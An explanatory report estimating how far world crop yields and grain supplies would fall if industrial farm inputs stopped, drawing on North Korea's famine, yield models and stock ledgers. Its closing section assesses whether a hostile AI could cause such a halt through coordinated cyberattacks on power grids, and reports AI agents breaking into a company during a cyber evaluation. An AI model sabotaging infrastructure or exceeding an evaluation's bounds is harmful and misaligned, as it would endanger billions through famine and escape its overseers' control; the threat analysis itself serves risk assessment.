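The highest estimates of deaths are the least credible because they rely on accounts from refugees, who came mostly from the worst-affected places and families. Haggard and Noland estimate that about 4 million people, including soldiers and residents of Pyongyang, had some protection from starvation. Applying the 12% death rate to the other 18 million gives just over 2 million deaths, which they regard as an absolute upper limit. Most of Natsios's range of 2–3 million is above that limit. Haggard and Noland favour an estimate of 600,000 to 1 million deaths, or 3–5% of the population.

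The census estimates avoid the bias of refugee interviews but depend on data from a government with reasons to hide deaths. A 2011 US Census Bureau reassessment put excess deaths at 500,000–600,000 for 1993–2000. Estimates from the more careful studies range from about 240,000 to 1 million.

Many of the deaths were from disease rather than starvation. In a Good Friends survey, refugees attributed 51% of deaths in their families to disease alone and 33% to starvation. Energy shortages contributed to disease as well as hunger, because hospitals had no heating and many people lacked fuel to boil drinking water.

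### The speed of the collapse

The famine began about three or four years after North Korea lost its Soviet trade in 1990–1991, and deaths peaked a few years later. Chinese fuel and grain, smaller rations and any government food stocks delayed the famine. Farms never lost all their inputs. In the late 1990s they still received about a fifth of their normal fertilizer and most of their irrigation water, and production stopped falling. WFP put the 1999 harvest at 3.8 million tonnes, about the same as the American estimate for 1995.

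If supplies of fuel, fertilizer and electricity stopped suddenly and completely, harvests would fall faster and further than they did in North Korea. Once stocks ran out, farmers would not have even a partial supply of fertilizer or power, and they would not have years to train oxen or move workers back to the land. Williams and colleagues warned that a long grid failure during the irrigation season could destroy nearly the whole crop in key regions, even though pumps had received three quarters of their power until then.

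North Korea also had neighbours and donors whose farms were working normally. In 1997 it imported 1.6 million tonnes of grain, including aid, enough to meet the UN agencies' minimum for nearly 10 million people.

In other ways, North Korea's experience may make the danger of losing these inputs look greater than it is. Few countries combine such a cold climate and so little farmland with a government so unwilling to trade or ask for help. Cuba lost Soviet support and much of its oil at about the same time but avoided a famine.

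## Models of world yields without industrial inputs

North Korean farms lost most, but not all, of their fertilizer and fuel in the 1990s. Researchers have used models to estimate how much a complete, worldwide loss would reduce yields. They usually model a global catastrophic infrastructure loss, the literature's term for a worldwide loss of electricity and the industry that depends on it. This would cut off the same supplies as an input halt. Their estimates for the main crops range from about 35% to 60% below today's yields.

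*Simulating potential yield if industry is disabled* (Mörsdorf, 2021) traces the oldest estimate, a 60% loss, to a 2016 conference paper by Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, who drew on earlier literature and assumed that yields would return to pre-industrial levels. In Mörsdorf's data, wheat averaged 3.1 tonnes per hectare worldwide around 2010. A 60% loss would leave 1.2 tonnes, about what farms near Rothamsted harvested in the 1840s.

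The result depends on which pre-industrial yield one chooses. Mörsdorf also cites a finding that staple crop yields have at least quadrupled since before the Industrial Revolution, and reversing that gain would cut yields by at least 75%. Unlike farmers of the past, farmers after a halt would have improved crop varieties and soil enriched by decades of fertilizer, but few draft animals and little manure.

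### A regression on the world's cropland

Moersdorf and colleagues wanted separate estimates for each crop and region. They divided the world's cropland into cells about 9 kilometres across and collected yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat from around 2010. These crops supply 57% of the calories and 61% of the protein that people eat. The researchers then fitted a regression, a statistical method that estimates how yields vary with several factors at once:

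- nitrogen from fertilizer and manure, in kilograms per hectare
- the combined weight of 20 pesticide ingredients per hectare
- the share of cropland under irrigation
- whether farmers use machinery, as a simple yes or no
- temperature, length of the growing season, and soil and terrain

The regression has the form:

ln Y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Y is the expected yield, each x is one of the factors, and each b is a coefficient estimated from the data. Because the left side is a logarithm, each input multiplies the yield by a certain amount. In the 2021 version of the model, for example, machinery had a coefficient of 0.279 for wheat, so mechanized cells yielded e^0.279 = 1.32 times as much as similar cells without machinery. Losing the machinery would cut the yield by 24%.

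The researchers left out cells with less than 100 hectares of a crop, which removed 44–72% of the cells but only 1.6–3.2% of production. They fitted the model to 80% of the remaining cells and tested it on the other 20%. Then they changed the inputs to represent two periods after the catastrophe:

| Input | Phase 1 (first year) | Phase 2 (second year onwards) |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen fertilizer | About 12% of normal | None |
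| Pesticides | About 12% of normal | None |
| Machinery | Normal | None |
| Powered irrigation | None | None |
| Manure nitrogen | About 8 kg per hectare | About 8 kg per hectare |

The manure comes from draft cattle, each producing about 40 kilograms of nitrogen a year and working 5 hectares. In phase 1, every cell gets the same fraction of its usual fertilizer, which is a favourable assumption because an unequal distribution would lose more grain.

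The 12% comes from FAO's 2017 projection that nitrogen supply would exceed demand by 14.5 million tonnes in 2020, when farmers would use 118.8 million. The projection compares what factories could supply with what buyers would want, so the surplus is mainly spare factory capacity, which would be useless after a halt. Moersdorf and colleagues treat it as fertilizer in storage. Actual stocks could be well above or below 12%, depending on the season. The researchers found no figures for surplus pesticides and assumed the same share.

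Land with diesel pumps is also counted as unirrigated in both phases, even though tractors still have diesel in phase 1. Farmers who could spare some of that fuel for pumping would lose less yield in the first year.

### Losses by crop and region

The table gives the predicted losses, with average yields around 2010 from Mörsdorf's data.

| Crop | Average yield (t/ha) | Loss in phase 1 | Loss in phase 2 |
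|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 5.5 | 30% | 48% |
| Wheat | 3.1 | 37% | 48% |
| Rice | 4.4 | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 2.5 | 15% | 42% |

The average loss, weighted by each crop's production in 2010, is about 31% in phase 1 and 44% in phase 2. These are losses of yield, calculated as if farmers still harvested all their land. If farmers without machinery also harvested 10% less land, production in phase 2 would fall by about half.

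Soybeans do well in phase 1 because they fix their own nitrogen and the machinery is still running. Losing machinery then cuts their yield by up to 36%, more than losing any other input does. Maize yields fall most from losing irrigation, by up to 40%. Rice loses little more in phase 2 than in phase 1, because it has already lost its pumped water and most of its fertilizer, and because machinery made less difference to rice than to the other crops in the 2021 version.

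Losses are largest where farming is most industrialized. In North America and Oceania, yields fall by about 30% in phase 1 and 48% in phase 2. In Europe and South America, they fall by about 25% and 44%. Losses average 32% in Asia and 26% in Africa, and differ little between the two phases on either continent. In central Europe and some other intensively farmed areas, losses reach 75%.

Maize losses in phase 1 are concentrated in the central United States, southern Brazil, southern India and the Nile region. In phase 2 they spread to Argentina, South Africa, Ukraine, central Europe and northern China. Wheat yields fall substantially in almost every wheat-growing region.

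The African results are the least certain because the maps of pesticides and machinery leave out many African cells. Mörsdorf judged that only the maize model had enough data to give usable results for most of the continent.

### Why some losses are exaggerated

Moersdorf and colleagues calculate losses in a way that makes them larger than the regression implies. Suppose one cell yields 10 tonnes of maize per hectare and another yields 4. The regression predicts 7 tonnes for both with today's inputs and 5 without them, a loss of 29%.

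The researchers compare the predicted 5 tonnes with each cell's actual yield rather than with the other prediction. The first cell loses 50%, and the second appears to gain 25%. They consider a gain unrealistic, so they change it to zero. The combined yield then falls from 14 to 9 tonnes, a loss of 36% instead of 29%.

Mörsdorf published the 2021 results both ways:

| Crop | Phase 1, counting gains | Phase 1, gains set to zero | Phase 2, counting gains | Phase 2, gains set to zero |
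|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 20% | 29% | 40% | 45% |
| Wheat | 28% | 35% | 43% | 46% |
| Rice | 28% | 33% | 33% | 37% |
| Soybeans | 10% | 17% | 36% | 38% |

Setting the gains to zero adds 5–9 percentage points to the losses in phase 1 and 2–5 points in phase 2. It probably inflates the 2023 results by a similar amount.

The comparison with actual yields also exaggerates the worst local losses. A cell with an unusually high yield appears to lose a great deal partly because the regression predicts a more ordinary yield for it even with inputs. Losses of 75% in central Europe are still plausible, since English wheat trials show long-term losses of that size from lack of nitrogen alone.

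The test results of the 2021 version suggest that predictions for single cells are typically off by about 40–60%. The researchers call the fit good by a benchmark that the economist Daniel McFadden proposed for models of people's travel choices, but it is a poor guide to how accurately a model predicts crop yields. Averages over many cells should be more reliable, but only if the errors are not all in the same direction.

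### Too little effect from nitrogen

Other flaws make the model underestimate losses, and the most serious concerns nitrogen. Moersdorf and colleagues report that going from the highest nitrogen rate in their data to the lowest cuts wheat yield by 45%. In the 2021 data, the highest rate they kept was about 380 kilograms per hectare. If the 2023 maximum was similar and the minimum was near zero, the coefficient is −ln(0.55)/380, or about 0.0016 per kilogram. The table compares the losses this coefficient implies with those from van Grinsven and colleagues' long-term response curve, for a soil that supplies 30 kilograms of nitrogen.

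| Nitrogen applied (kg/ha) | Loss if halved, regression | Loss if halved, field trials | Loss if stopped, regression | Loss if stopped, field trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 14% | 21% | 26% | 76% |
| 87 | 7% | 29% | 13% | 68% |

On a more fertile soil the trials would give smaller losses, but still well above those from the regression.

The regression underestimates the loss when nitrogen falls to almost nothing, partly because of the shape of its equation. Each extra kilogram of nitrogen multiplies the yield by the same factor, so the last kilograms add more grain than the first, whereas field trials show the opposite.

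Errors in the maps weaken the estimated effect further. If a map puts heavy fertilizer use in the wrong places, the regression underestimates the connection between fertilizer and yield. One cell of the fertilizer map covers 36 cells of the yield map. Mörsdorf also found that the highest yields and the highest input rates were rarely in the same cells. For maize, 2,937 extreme values were spread over 2,615 cells, whereas many would coincide on accurate maps.

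The 2021 version included phosphate as a separate input and produced strange results: more nitrogen slightly lowered maize yields, and more phosphate lowered wheat yields. Farmers usually apply the two together, which makes their effects hard to separate in a regression. Moersdorf and colleagues later dropped phosphate and used nitrogen to represent both, so their estimated effect of nitrogen should be larger than the effect of nitrogen alone.

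For rice, their article gives two incompatible figures for the maximum effect of nitrogen, 45% in one sentence and 18% a few lines later. The coefficient in the 2021 version is rounded and fits either figure, so it cannot show which is correct.

### Machinery, pesticides and seed

Mörsdorf took the machinery data from a map of tillage methods, which were inferred from field size, crop type, income and other characteristics rather than from counts of tractors. A cell can therefore count as mechanized partly because it has large fields in a rich country. Farmers in rich countries also tend to have better seed, advice and roads, all of which raise yields.

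This probably explains why wheat loses 24% of its yield without machinery in the 2021 model, nearly twice the 13% that the regression implies for nitrogen at the world's average rate. Tractors mainly save labour. A field ploughed with oxen and sown on time can yield about as much as one ploughed with a tractor, although farms that suddenly lost their tractors would miss many sowing and harvest dates.

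The model has no data on seed or crop varieties. Moersdorf and colleagues think this makes their estimated losses too small, because many modern varieties need high inputs and farmers could not buy new hybrid maize seed. But good seed is usually found together with fertilizer and machinery, so the regression attributes part of its benefit to them. Removing machinery from the model therefore also removes some of the benefit of good seed, even though wheat and rice growers could keep replanting their own. This would make the estimated losses too large, and it is unclear which effect is bigger.

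The pesticide results are also doubtful. The model predicts that rice yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides, whereas rice in Chinese field trials yielded 36% less without pest control. The researchers suspect that mismatched maps caused the discrepancy. Another possible reason is that farmers spray most where pests are worst. The pesticide map may also be wrong, because its makers extrapolated from American data to the rest of the world. The 35% loss for rice is probably too low for this reason.

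### Inputs that depend on each other

In the model, removing an input cuts the yield by the same percentage whatever other inputs the field has. If losing nitrogen halves the yield and losing water halves it again, a quarter remains. The law of the minimum implies a smaller combined loss, so the model can overstate the harm from losing several inputs together.

It can also understate the harm from losing an input that a crop cannot do without. Irrigation accounts for at most 40% of maize yield in the model, so maize in a desert would still produce at least 60% of its normal yield after the pumps stopped, when in reality it would produce nothing. *Agricultural input contributions to global crop yields* (Ahvo, 2022) cites a finding that modern varieties and fertilizer raise yields by 40% where rain or irrigation is plentiful but only 10% in harsher places, which also suggests that the inputs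 interact.

Using differences between places to predict change over time has a more basic problem. An Ethiopian farmer who uses no fertilizer may have trained oxen, local seed and a suitable mix of crops. A Nebraska farmer who suddenly lost diesel and fertilizer would have none of these and could do worse than the comparison predicts. However, the Nebraska soil would still contain nitrogen from earlier fertilizer, which would help the first few harvests. The model omits this reserve, so the difference between its two phases comes entirely from the assumed stocks of inputs.

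### Halving all inputs

Ahvo, Heino and colleagues (2023) modelled a partial loss of inputs worldwide in *Agricultural input shocks affect crop yields more in the high-yielding areas*. They used a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts the data with a series of simple tests, such as whether a cell receives more than 50 kilograms of nitrogen. The method can therefore represent yields that rise steeply and then level off, and inputs whose effects depend on each other.

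Halving all the inputs studied cut world maize production by up to 26% and wheat by up to 21%. Fertilizer shortages caused the largest losses, and the most productive regions lost the most. In the earlier thesis version, which varied fertilizers, machinery and pesticides, Ahvo found that low-yielding areas seldom lost much.

These losses are close to the 21–29% that field trials imply for halving nitrogen alone. The agreement is reassuring, but the comparison is inexact because the model also halves the other inputs. According to the dataset description, *Data for article Agricultural input shocks affect crop yields*, the model includes the nitrogen, phosphorus and organic carbon already in the soil. If the scenario keeps these at today's levels, the results leave out any later decline in soil fertility.

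Doubling these losses would underestimate the effect of a complete halt, because yield falls faster as the cut deepens. A random forest is also poorly suited to predicting that effect, because it can only average yields that occur in its data. Few productive farms use no fertilizer, so the model would estimate their unfertilized yields mainly from poor farms in other conditions.

Economic models are even less informative about a halt in input supplies. Ahvo notes that in most of them, farmers use only a few percent less of an input when its price doubles. These models deal with shortages like those of 2022 and 2026, when farmers could still buy fertilizer if they paid enough.

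### Crop simulations

A crop simulation model calculates a plant's daily growth from the weather, soil and farming methods. Unlike a regression on yields from a single period, it could track soil nitrogen from one harvest to the next. Mörsdorf judged that this approach would take too much time and data for a first estimate, and found that the existing models dealt poorly with pesticides and changes in farming methods.

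Braide, Thomas and Robertson (2026), in *Predicting Agricultural Productivity Under Climate Change Using Crop Yield Emulator*, built a fast approximation of DSSAT, a widely used crop simulation model. Their emulator estimates yields from temperature, rainfall, carbon dioxide and nitrogen. They designed it for large-scale studies of crop yields under climate change, but researchers could adapt the approach to estimate the worldwide effect of losing nitrogen. Estimating the effects of losing pesticides, machinery and seed would still require other methods.

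Barbieri and colleagues modeled a fully organic world and found a 57% drop in food energy from cropland. Their scenario is closer to a halt in industrial inputs, although farmers in it still use tractors and pumps.

### Models compared with trials and national cases

Wheat grown without nitrogen on Broadbalk yields 75–90% less than wheat given 144 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, while in the regression, world wheat yields fall by 48% on average without any industrial inputs. The regression's figure is lower partly because much of the world's wheat already yields less than fertilized wheat on Broadbalk. If the world average fell from 3.1 tonnes per hectare to the 1.0–1.5 tonnes that unfertilized wheat usually yields on Broadbalk, the loss would be about 50–70%. Many farmers, especially in Africa, already use little fertilizer and could lose almost nothing.

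However, low-input farms cannot explain the whole gap. Moersdorf and colleagues weight their averages by production, so productive, well-fertilized land counts for more. The regression also predicts yields that are too high for the poorest cells and often too low for the best. In the 2021 version, the lowest rice yield it predicted anywhere in phase 2 was about 1.4 tonnes per hectare, so it could not predict a failed crop, although some cells actually yielded only 0.1 tonnes even with today's inputs.

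The national cases also suggest that the predicted losses for rice are too small. Sri Lankan rice yields fell by 37% in the main season after the fertilizer ban, although farmers kept their machinery and most of their irrigation. The model predicts a loss of only 32% in phase 1, when farms worldwide have also lost their powered pumps. In North Korea, rice and maize yields fell to about half of normal while farms still received about a fifth of their fertilizer. The model predicts losses of 35% for rice and 48% for maize when no fertilizer is left. However, the estimates of normal North Korean yields may be too high, which would exaggerate the losses there.

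A rough calculation from field trials gives a larger long-term loss for cereals. At the world's average fertilizer rate of 87 kilograms per hectare, the long-term curve gives a loss of 35% on soil that supplies 88 kilograms of nitrogen and 68% on soil that supplies 30, with a midpoint of about 50%. Crops without pest control lost 28–36% of their yield in the Chinese trials, but weeds reduce yields by a smaller share when nitrogen is scarce, so a fifth may be more realistic. Losing half the yield and then a fifth of the remainder leaves 40% of the original yield.

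That is a 60% loss, the same as the estimate based on pre-industrial yields, even without counting the loss of pumped water or hybrid maize seed. The exact match is a coincidence, and flooded rice and soybeans would lose less, but the result suggests that 35–48% is too low for the long-term loss of wheat and maize. The regression may be more accurate for the second harvest after a halt, because soils would still be releasing nitrogen from earlier fertilizer, which would offset some of the losses that the model underestimates.

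## From lower yields to food shortage, harvest by harvest

People directly eat only about two-fifths of the world's grain harvest. Animals and industry use most of the rest, and people could eat much of that grain instead. So if the harvest fell by 48%, people would not have to eat 48% less grain.

### Where the world's grain goes

FAO forecasts that the world will harvest 3,000 million tonnes of cereals in 2026 and use 2,974 million in the 2026/27 season. FAO's *Food Outlook* (November 2025) divides use in the 2025/26 season into food, feed and other uses. The table gives its forecasts in millions of tonnes. The figures for wheat and rice are calculated by subtraction.

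| Grain | Food | Feed | Other uses | Stocks at the end of the season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize and other coarse grains | 234 | 927 | 414 | 372 |
| Wheat and rice | 988 | 181 | 186 | 544 |
| All cereals | 1,222 | 1,108 | 600 | 916 |

People therefore eat about 42% of the grain the world uses, and animals eat 38%. The other 20% is seed, grain lost after harvest, and raw material for products such as ethanol, starch and beer. FAO has since raised its estimate of total use in that season by about 1%, which barely changes these shares. OECD's *Cereals*, a set of projections to 2035, implies that food and feed take slightly lower shares today, just under 40% and just under 34%, with more going to industry.

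Most feed grain is maize, and nearly all the rest is barley, sorghum and wheat. People can eat all of these, although many would have to learn how to cook them. Living almost entirely on maize causes pellagra, a vitamin deficiency, unless people cook the grain with slaked lime or eat enough other food.

### How long stored grain would last

FAO expects world cereal stocks to reach a record 979.9 million tonnes by the end of the 2026/27 season, according to *الفاو* from Syria's state news agency, SANA. In November, FAO's *World Food Situation* (2026) put the stocks-to-use ratio, which is stored grain as a share of one year's consumption, at 32.4%, slightly above the previous season's. Early in 2026, FAO had expected that previous season's ratio to be the highest since 2001, so a halt now would begin with unusually full stores.

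At the ordinary rate of use, 980 million tonnes of grain would last four months. If none of it went to animals or industry, it would cover direct food use for more than nine months. If people had nothing else to eat and each needed 2,100 kilocalories a day, it would last six to seven months.

These figures show stocks at their lowest point of the year, because FAO counts them at the end of each country's season, just before the new crop comes in. For most of the year, the world also holds part of the last harvest.

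The stocks are concentrated in a few countries. China holds about half of the world's stored wheat and more than half of its stored maize and rice, according to US Department of Agriculture estimates from recent years. China does not publish full figures for its reserves, so a large part of the world total is an estimate. The main exporting countries hold less. In the 2025 forecasts, their stocks equalled 21.7% of what they use and export in a year, and only 12.9% for coarse grains. AgroSpectrum Asia's *FAO’s latest outlook paints a picture of record harvests* reports that wheat stocks grew most in China and India that season, while Brazil and the United States accounted for most of the growth in coarse grain stocks.

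The United States could live on stored food far longer than the world as a whole. Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, imagined that every crop died at once and that the country could not import food. Stored food would last 21–22 months if this happened in September, when stocks are lowest, and almost 70 months if it happened in December, after the maize and soybean harvests.

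These results depend on strict rationing. Americans would eat an average of 2,100 kilocalories a day, cut household waste from about 33% of food to 13%, and keep all edible crops for themselves. In September, stored crops would then provide food for 617 days, stored meat, milk and eggs for 24 days, and slaughtered livestock for 44 days. Richards chose the United States partly because it stores much more food per person than most countries.

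Richards also assumes that industry is undamaged, which would not be true in an input halt. The country could then use its two years to build factories that feed natural gas to edible bacteria. These would need about 16% of US gas production and 6% of US electricity, and a halt might cut off both. In a halt, however, farmers could still grow crops, and even a poor harvest would replace some of the food people ate.

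### A ledger for three harvests

If a normal harvest is 100 units, one unit is 30 million tonnes. People eat 41 units a year directly, animals eat 37, and about 32 are in storage when the new harvest begins.

Some grain is never available to eat. Seed takes roughly 2 units a year, and the ledger assumes that a tenth of each harvest is lost before it reaches a kitchen. The OECD estimates losses and waste at 14–15% of production, but that figure includes food that households throw away, which the FAO counts as food use.

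The table shows the result for three losses of production. The first two are close to the phase 1 and phase 2 results in the model by Moersdorf and colleagues. The third is the long-term loss that field trials imply for heavily fertilized wheat on soil that supplies little nitrogen.

| | Normal year | 30% loss | 48% loss | 75% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 100 | 70 | 52 | 25 |
| Seed and losses | 12 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
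| Grain left to use | 88 | 61 | 45 | 20 |
| Direct food use | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Surplus or shortfall | +47 | +20 | +4 | −21 |

In a normal year, animals and industry use nearly all of the 47 units that people do not eat. They could have 20 units after a 30% loss and 4 after a 48% loss. A harvest 75% below normal would cover only half of what people eat directly, even if animals and industry got nothing.

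After a 30% loss, the amount of grain people get would depend largely on how much is diverted from animals and industry. People would get 29 units instead of 41 if every use shrank in proportion, but only 14 if animals and industry kept their full supply.

Stocks would cover the shortfall for a while. The next table starts with 32 units in storage and assumes the same loss at every harvest.

| Loss at each harvest | Stocks one year after the first harvest | After the second | After the third |
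|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 52 | 72 | 92 |
| 48% | 36 | 40 | 44 |
| 75% | 11 | none, and 10 units short | none, and 21 units short |

With a 75% loss, people would have enough grain in the first year, three quarters of their usual amount in the second, and half in the third. After a 30% loss, farmers would in practice keep more animals, because no one would let stocks grow to 92 units while animals went hungry.

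Harvests no longer cover direct food use once the loss passes about 52%, so the 48% case is close to the limit. If farmers also harvested 10% less land, production would fall slightly short of that need. The rough calculation from field trials gave a long-term loss of 60% for wheat and maize. If all cereals lost that much, the shortfall in food for people would be 7 units a year, and the 32 units in storage would fill the gap for four years.

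The same percentage loss at every harvest is also unrealistic, because soils lose their remaining nitrogen gradually. If the first three harvests fell by 30%, 48% and 60%, stocks would be 52, 56 and 49 units respectively. On these figures, three bad harvests would not by themselves exhaust the world's grain. An average worldwide loss of 75% within three harvests would probably require another problem besides a lack of nitrogen, such as farmers being unable to sow or reap large areas.

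### Grain and the rest of the diet

Covering direct food use does not ensure that everyone is adequately fed, because the 41 units provide only about 1,400 kilocalories per person per day, roughly half of the world's food supply. The rest comes from animal products and other crops such as oilseeds, potatoes, sugar and fruit, which a halt would also reduce.

If people ate all the grain as it came in, a 30% loss would leave about 2,100 kilocalories per person a day from grain alone. A 48% loss would leave about 1,600, and a 75% loss about 700. Plant foods other than cereals provide roughly 1,000 kilocalories today. If they fell by half, grain and other plant foods together would provide about 2,100 after a 48% loss, without any meat or milk. This would be just enough if people shared the food equally and wasted almost none, and neither is likely.

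The ledger leaves out soybeans, which are a large reserve. The world grows more than 400 million tonnes of them a year, and most of their protein goes to animals, but people could eat the beans instead.

### A halt before or after spring sowing

A halt after spring sowing in the Northern Hemisphere would spare most of the first harvest, because the crops would already have most of their nitrogen. But grain stocks would be lower than before sowing.

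To compare the two dates, suppose the world harvests all its grain on 1 September and uses it evenly through the year. This is a simplification, since Indian wheat and Brazilian maize are harvested at other times. On 1 March, half of the last harvest would remain, which with the 32 units in reserve makes 82 units. On 1 June, the total would be 57. If people stopped feeding grain to animals as soon as the halt began, 56 units would be left on 1 September after a March halt and 44 after a June halt.

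The table applies the full loss to every harvest after a March halt. After a June halt, the first harvest is assumed to lose only 10%, mainly from stopped pumps and spreading pests, and the full loss applies from the second harvest on.

| Start of the halt | Loss at later harvests | Stocks one year after the first harvest | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 30% | 76 | 96 | 116 |
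| 1 June | 30% | 82 | 102 | 122 |
| 1 March | 48% | 60 | 64 | 68 |
| 1 June | 48% | 82 | 86 | 90 |
| 1 March | 75% | 35 | 14 | none, and 7 units short |
| 1 June | 75% | 82 | 61 | 40 |

With a 30% loss, the date of the halt hardly matters, because the larger store in March makes up for most of the smaller harvest. With a 75% loss, a June halt leaves 47 more units than a March halt, which is over a year of direct food use. Grain would run short after the fifth harvest instead of the third.

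The advantage of a June halt depends on having diesel for the combines. If farmers could not harvest a third of that first crop, stocks a year later would be 55 units instead of 82. If the halt came in March, farmers would also need fuel for sowing. Both cases begin with more grain than the earlier ledger, which starts when stocks are at their lowest.

### Slaughter, transport and milling

The ledger's figures hold only if people stop feeding grain to animals immediately. Animals eat 0.7 units a week, almost as much as the 0.8 that people eat directly. If farmers kept feeding them for six months after a 48% loss, the animals would eat about 18 units, leaving stocks of 18 units instead of 36 a year after the first harvest.

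Farmers would have good reason to delay slaughter, since each would lose a herd that took years to build and might expect the power to come back soon. A government could order the slaughter, but it would need to decide early, possibly without knowing how long the halt would last.

Slaughtering livestock would mostly save grain rather than provide meat. Richards calculates that the chickens, pigs and cattle in the United States could feed its people for 165 days, but expects people to preserve only about 30% of that food because they could not process and store the rest in time. This estimate assumes working slaughterhouses and freezers. Without power, people would have to salt, smoke or dry the meat, and many animals in closed barns could die within hours after the ventilation stopped.

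Someone would also have to move the grain. Much of the world's feed maize is in farm bins or near feedlots, far from large cities. Moving a year's grain for direct food use 500 kilometres by truck would burn about 32 million tonnes of oil equivalent, a quarter of estimated world diesel stocks, in addition to the fuel for fieldwork. Rail and barges would need much less fuel, if they could run.

Grain also spoils more easily without power for dryers and fans. If post-harvest losses rose from a tenth of the crop to a fifth, a 48% drop in the harvest would leave 40 units, slightly less than people normally eat.

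Milling is a smaller problem. People can boil whole wheat and maize, or grind them by hand. At the world's average consumption, a family of five eats about 2 kilograms of cereals a day, which might take an hour or two to grind with a hand mill. Eating whole grain would also stretch the supply, because only about three quarters of the wheat ends up in white flour. Rice stored in its husk is harder to prepare, but people have long husked it by pounding.

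### Exports after a worldwide loss

Trade normally protects countries from bad harvests, because harvests rarely fail everywhere at once. Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues (2026), in *The Largest Crop Production Shocks*, used FAO data from 1961 to 2023 to find each country's largest fall in crop production. These falls averaged 29%, and Botswana's reached 80%. Drought was the most common cause. On average, a continent's production fell by more than 5% somewhere in the world every 1.8 years, but total world production fell by that much only once in the 63 years.

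Many countries have therefore experienced a loss of about 30%, but always while most of the world's farms were producing normally. A 30% loss worldwide would be six times the 5% threshold, which world production crossed only once in that period, and the world as a whole could not make up the loss with imports.

Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, modelled how a global catastrophic infrastructure loss would affect trade in wheat, maize, rice and soybeans. Using the phase 2 yields from Moersdorf and colleagues, they reduced each country's exports by the same percentage as its yield fell. Most countries lost 25–50% of their food imports. For wheat, most countries kept the same main trading partners, although a few, including the United Kingdom and Iran, moved to entirely different trading groups.

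The model's assumption that countries cut exports in proportion to yield is generous. Suppose a country harvests 100 tonnes of grain, uses 70 at home and exports 30. After a 48% loss it would harvest 52 tonnes, and in the model it would export about 16. But 52 tonnes is less than the country normally uses, so it could export grain only by cutting its own use. If its people eat two-fifths of the 70 tonnes directly, they need 28 tonnes, which leaves 24. Exporting 16 of those would leave about 8 tonnes for feed and industry, which normally use 42. Exporters would therefore have to slaughter many of their own animals to feed people abroad.

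The model also leaves out damage to ports, ships, fuel supplies and payment systems, and it assumes that countries cannot find new suppliers. It weights all land in a country equally when averaging yield losses, which probably understates losses in exporting countries that farm intensively. The actual fall in imports could well exceed 50%, especially if governments banned exports.

About 17% of the world's cereals are traded internationally, according to the OECD. If 25–50% of that trade stopped, 4–8% of a normal year's grain would stay in the countries that grew it instead of reaching buyers abroad. World supply totals would not show the change, because they include grain wherever it is. This is already happening on a small scale. FAO attributes much of the rise in world stocks in 2026/27 to wheat accumulating in Russia and Ukraine, where exports have been disrupted.

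## Whether an AI could halt these inputs for long enough

Even three increasingly poor harvests would probably not empty the world's grain stores by themselves. To starve much of humanity, a halt would therefore have to last for years or also stop people from moving food. The argument that a hostile AI could bring this about has four premises:

- The AI could stop farm inputs in most producing countries at about the same time.
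- It could keep them stopped past at least one sowing season.
- Repairs and manual operation would fail to restore enough of the supply.
- Stocks and substitutes would run out first.

An AI able to stop supplies in dozens of countries would probably also be good at hindering repairs. The premises are therefore not independent, and multiplying their separate probabilities would understate the chance that they are all true.

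### Who has argued for and against it

Moersdorf and colleagues list globally coordinated cyberattacks as one of four possible causes of a worldwide loss of infrastructure, alongside solar storms, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere and an extreme pandemic. They note that such attacks have so far been fairly limited. Their model assumes the grid has already failed, so it is not evidence that an attack could cause the failure.

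BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse* argues that AI could make such a collapse possible. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* compares the possible harm from an AI that could attack critical infrastructure on its own with that from nuclear weapons.

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report by the research institute RAND, covers nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate, but has no scenario in which an AI stops farm inputs. The omission is weak evidence against the argument, because RAND asked whether AI could kill everyone, and a famine could kill billions without killing everyone. In a separate RAND exercise, an AI controls water and power supplies, but that control is a premise of the exercise.

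In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, one of the extinction report's researchers listed four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of key physical systems, a way to get human help or stay hidden, and the ability to keep going without people. An AI trying to cause a famine would also need control of physical systems, and it might need to run without human support for as long as the halt lasted.

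### Stopping supplies in most countries at once

Hackers already use AI against industrial equipment. In August 2026, US agencies warned that AI had greatly reduced the skill and time needed to build tools for such attacks, according to The Record. A senior US energy official said in March that the country's grid was becoming more vulnerable, although it had so far avoided a large-scale breach (McDonnell 2026, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*).

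The best objection is the scale of the task. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, estimates in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* that an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to do $100 billion of damage. That is about 10,000 times the disruption that any cyberattack on a grid has caused.

The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid was far smaller than a six-month global blackout would be. *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (2026) calls it the first documented attack on critical industrial systems to cause a large blackout. About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours, which is at most 1.35 million customer-hours. GovAI's scenario comes to about 17 billion person-hours. Leaving 8 billion people without power for six months would be about 2,000 times that.

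Even insurers' extreme scenarios are regional. Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout* describes a Lloyd's of London scenario in which hackers leave 93 million people, about 1% of humanity, without electricity in 15 US states and Washington, D.C.

GovAI found no single technical obstacle to the $100 billion attack. The main limit seems to be coordinating many different skills against dozens to hundreds of targets. AI might loosen that limit, because many copies of one system can run at once. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. The evaluator METR reported in August that about 700 of them had joined the attack. But breaking into a software company's computers is very different from shutting down industrial plants in many countries.

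Fear of retaliation may also partly explain the absence of $100 billion attacks. GovAI thinks the most capable states might already be able to carry one out, but that they hold back outside wartime because the victim could strike back. This might not deter a hostile AI with no territory or population to protect, so the absence of such attacks is weaker evidence about what is possible than it seems.

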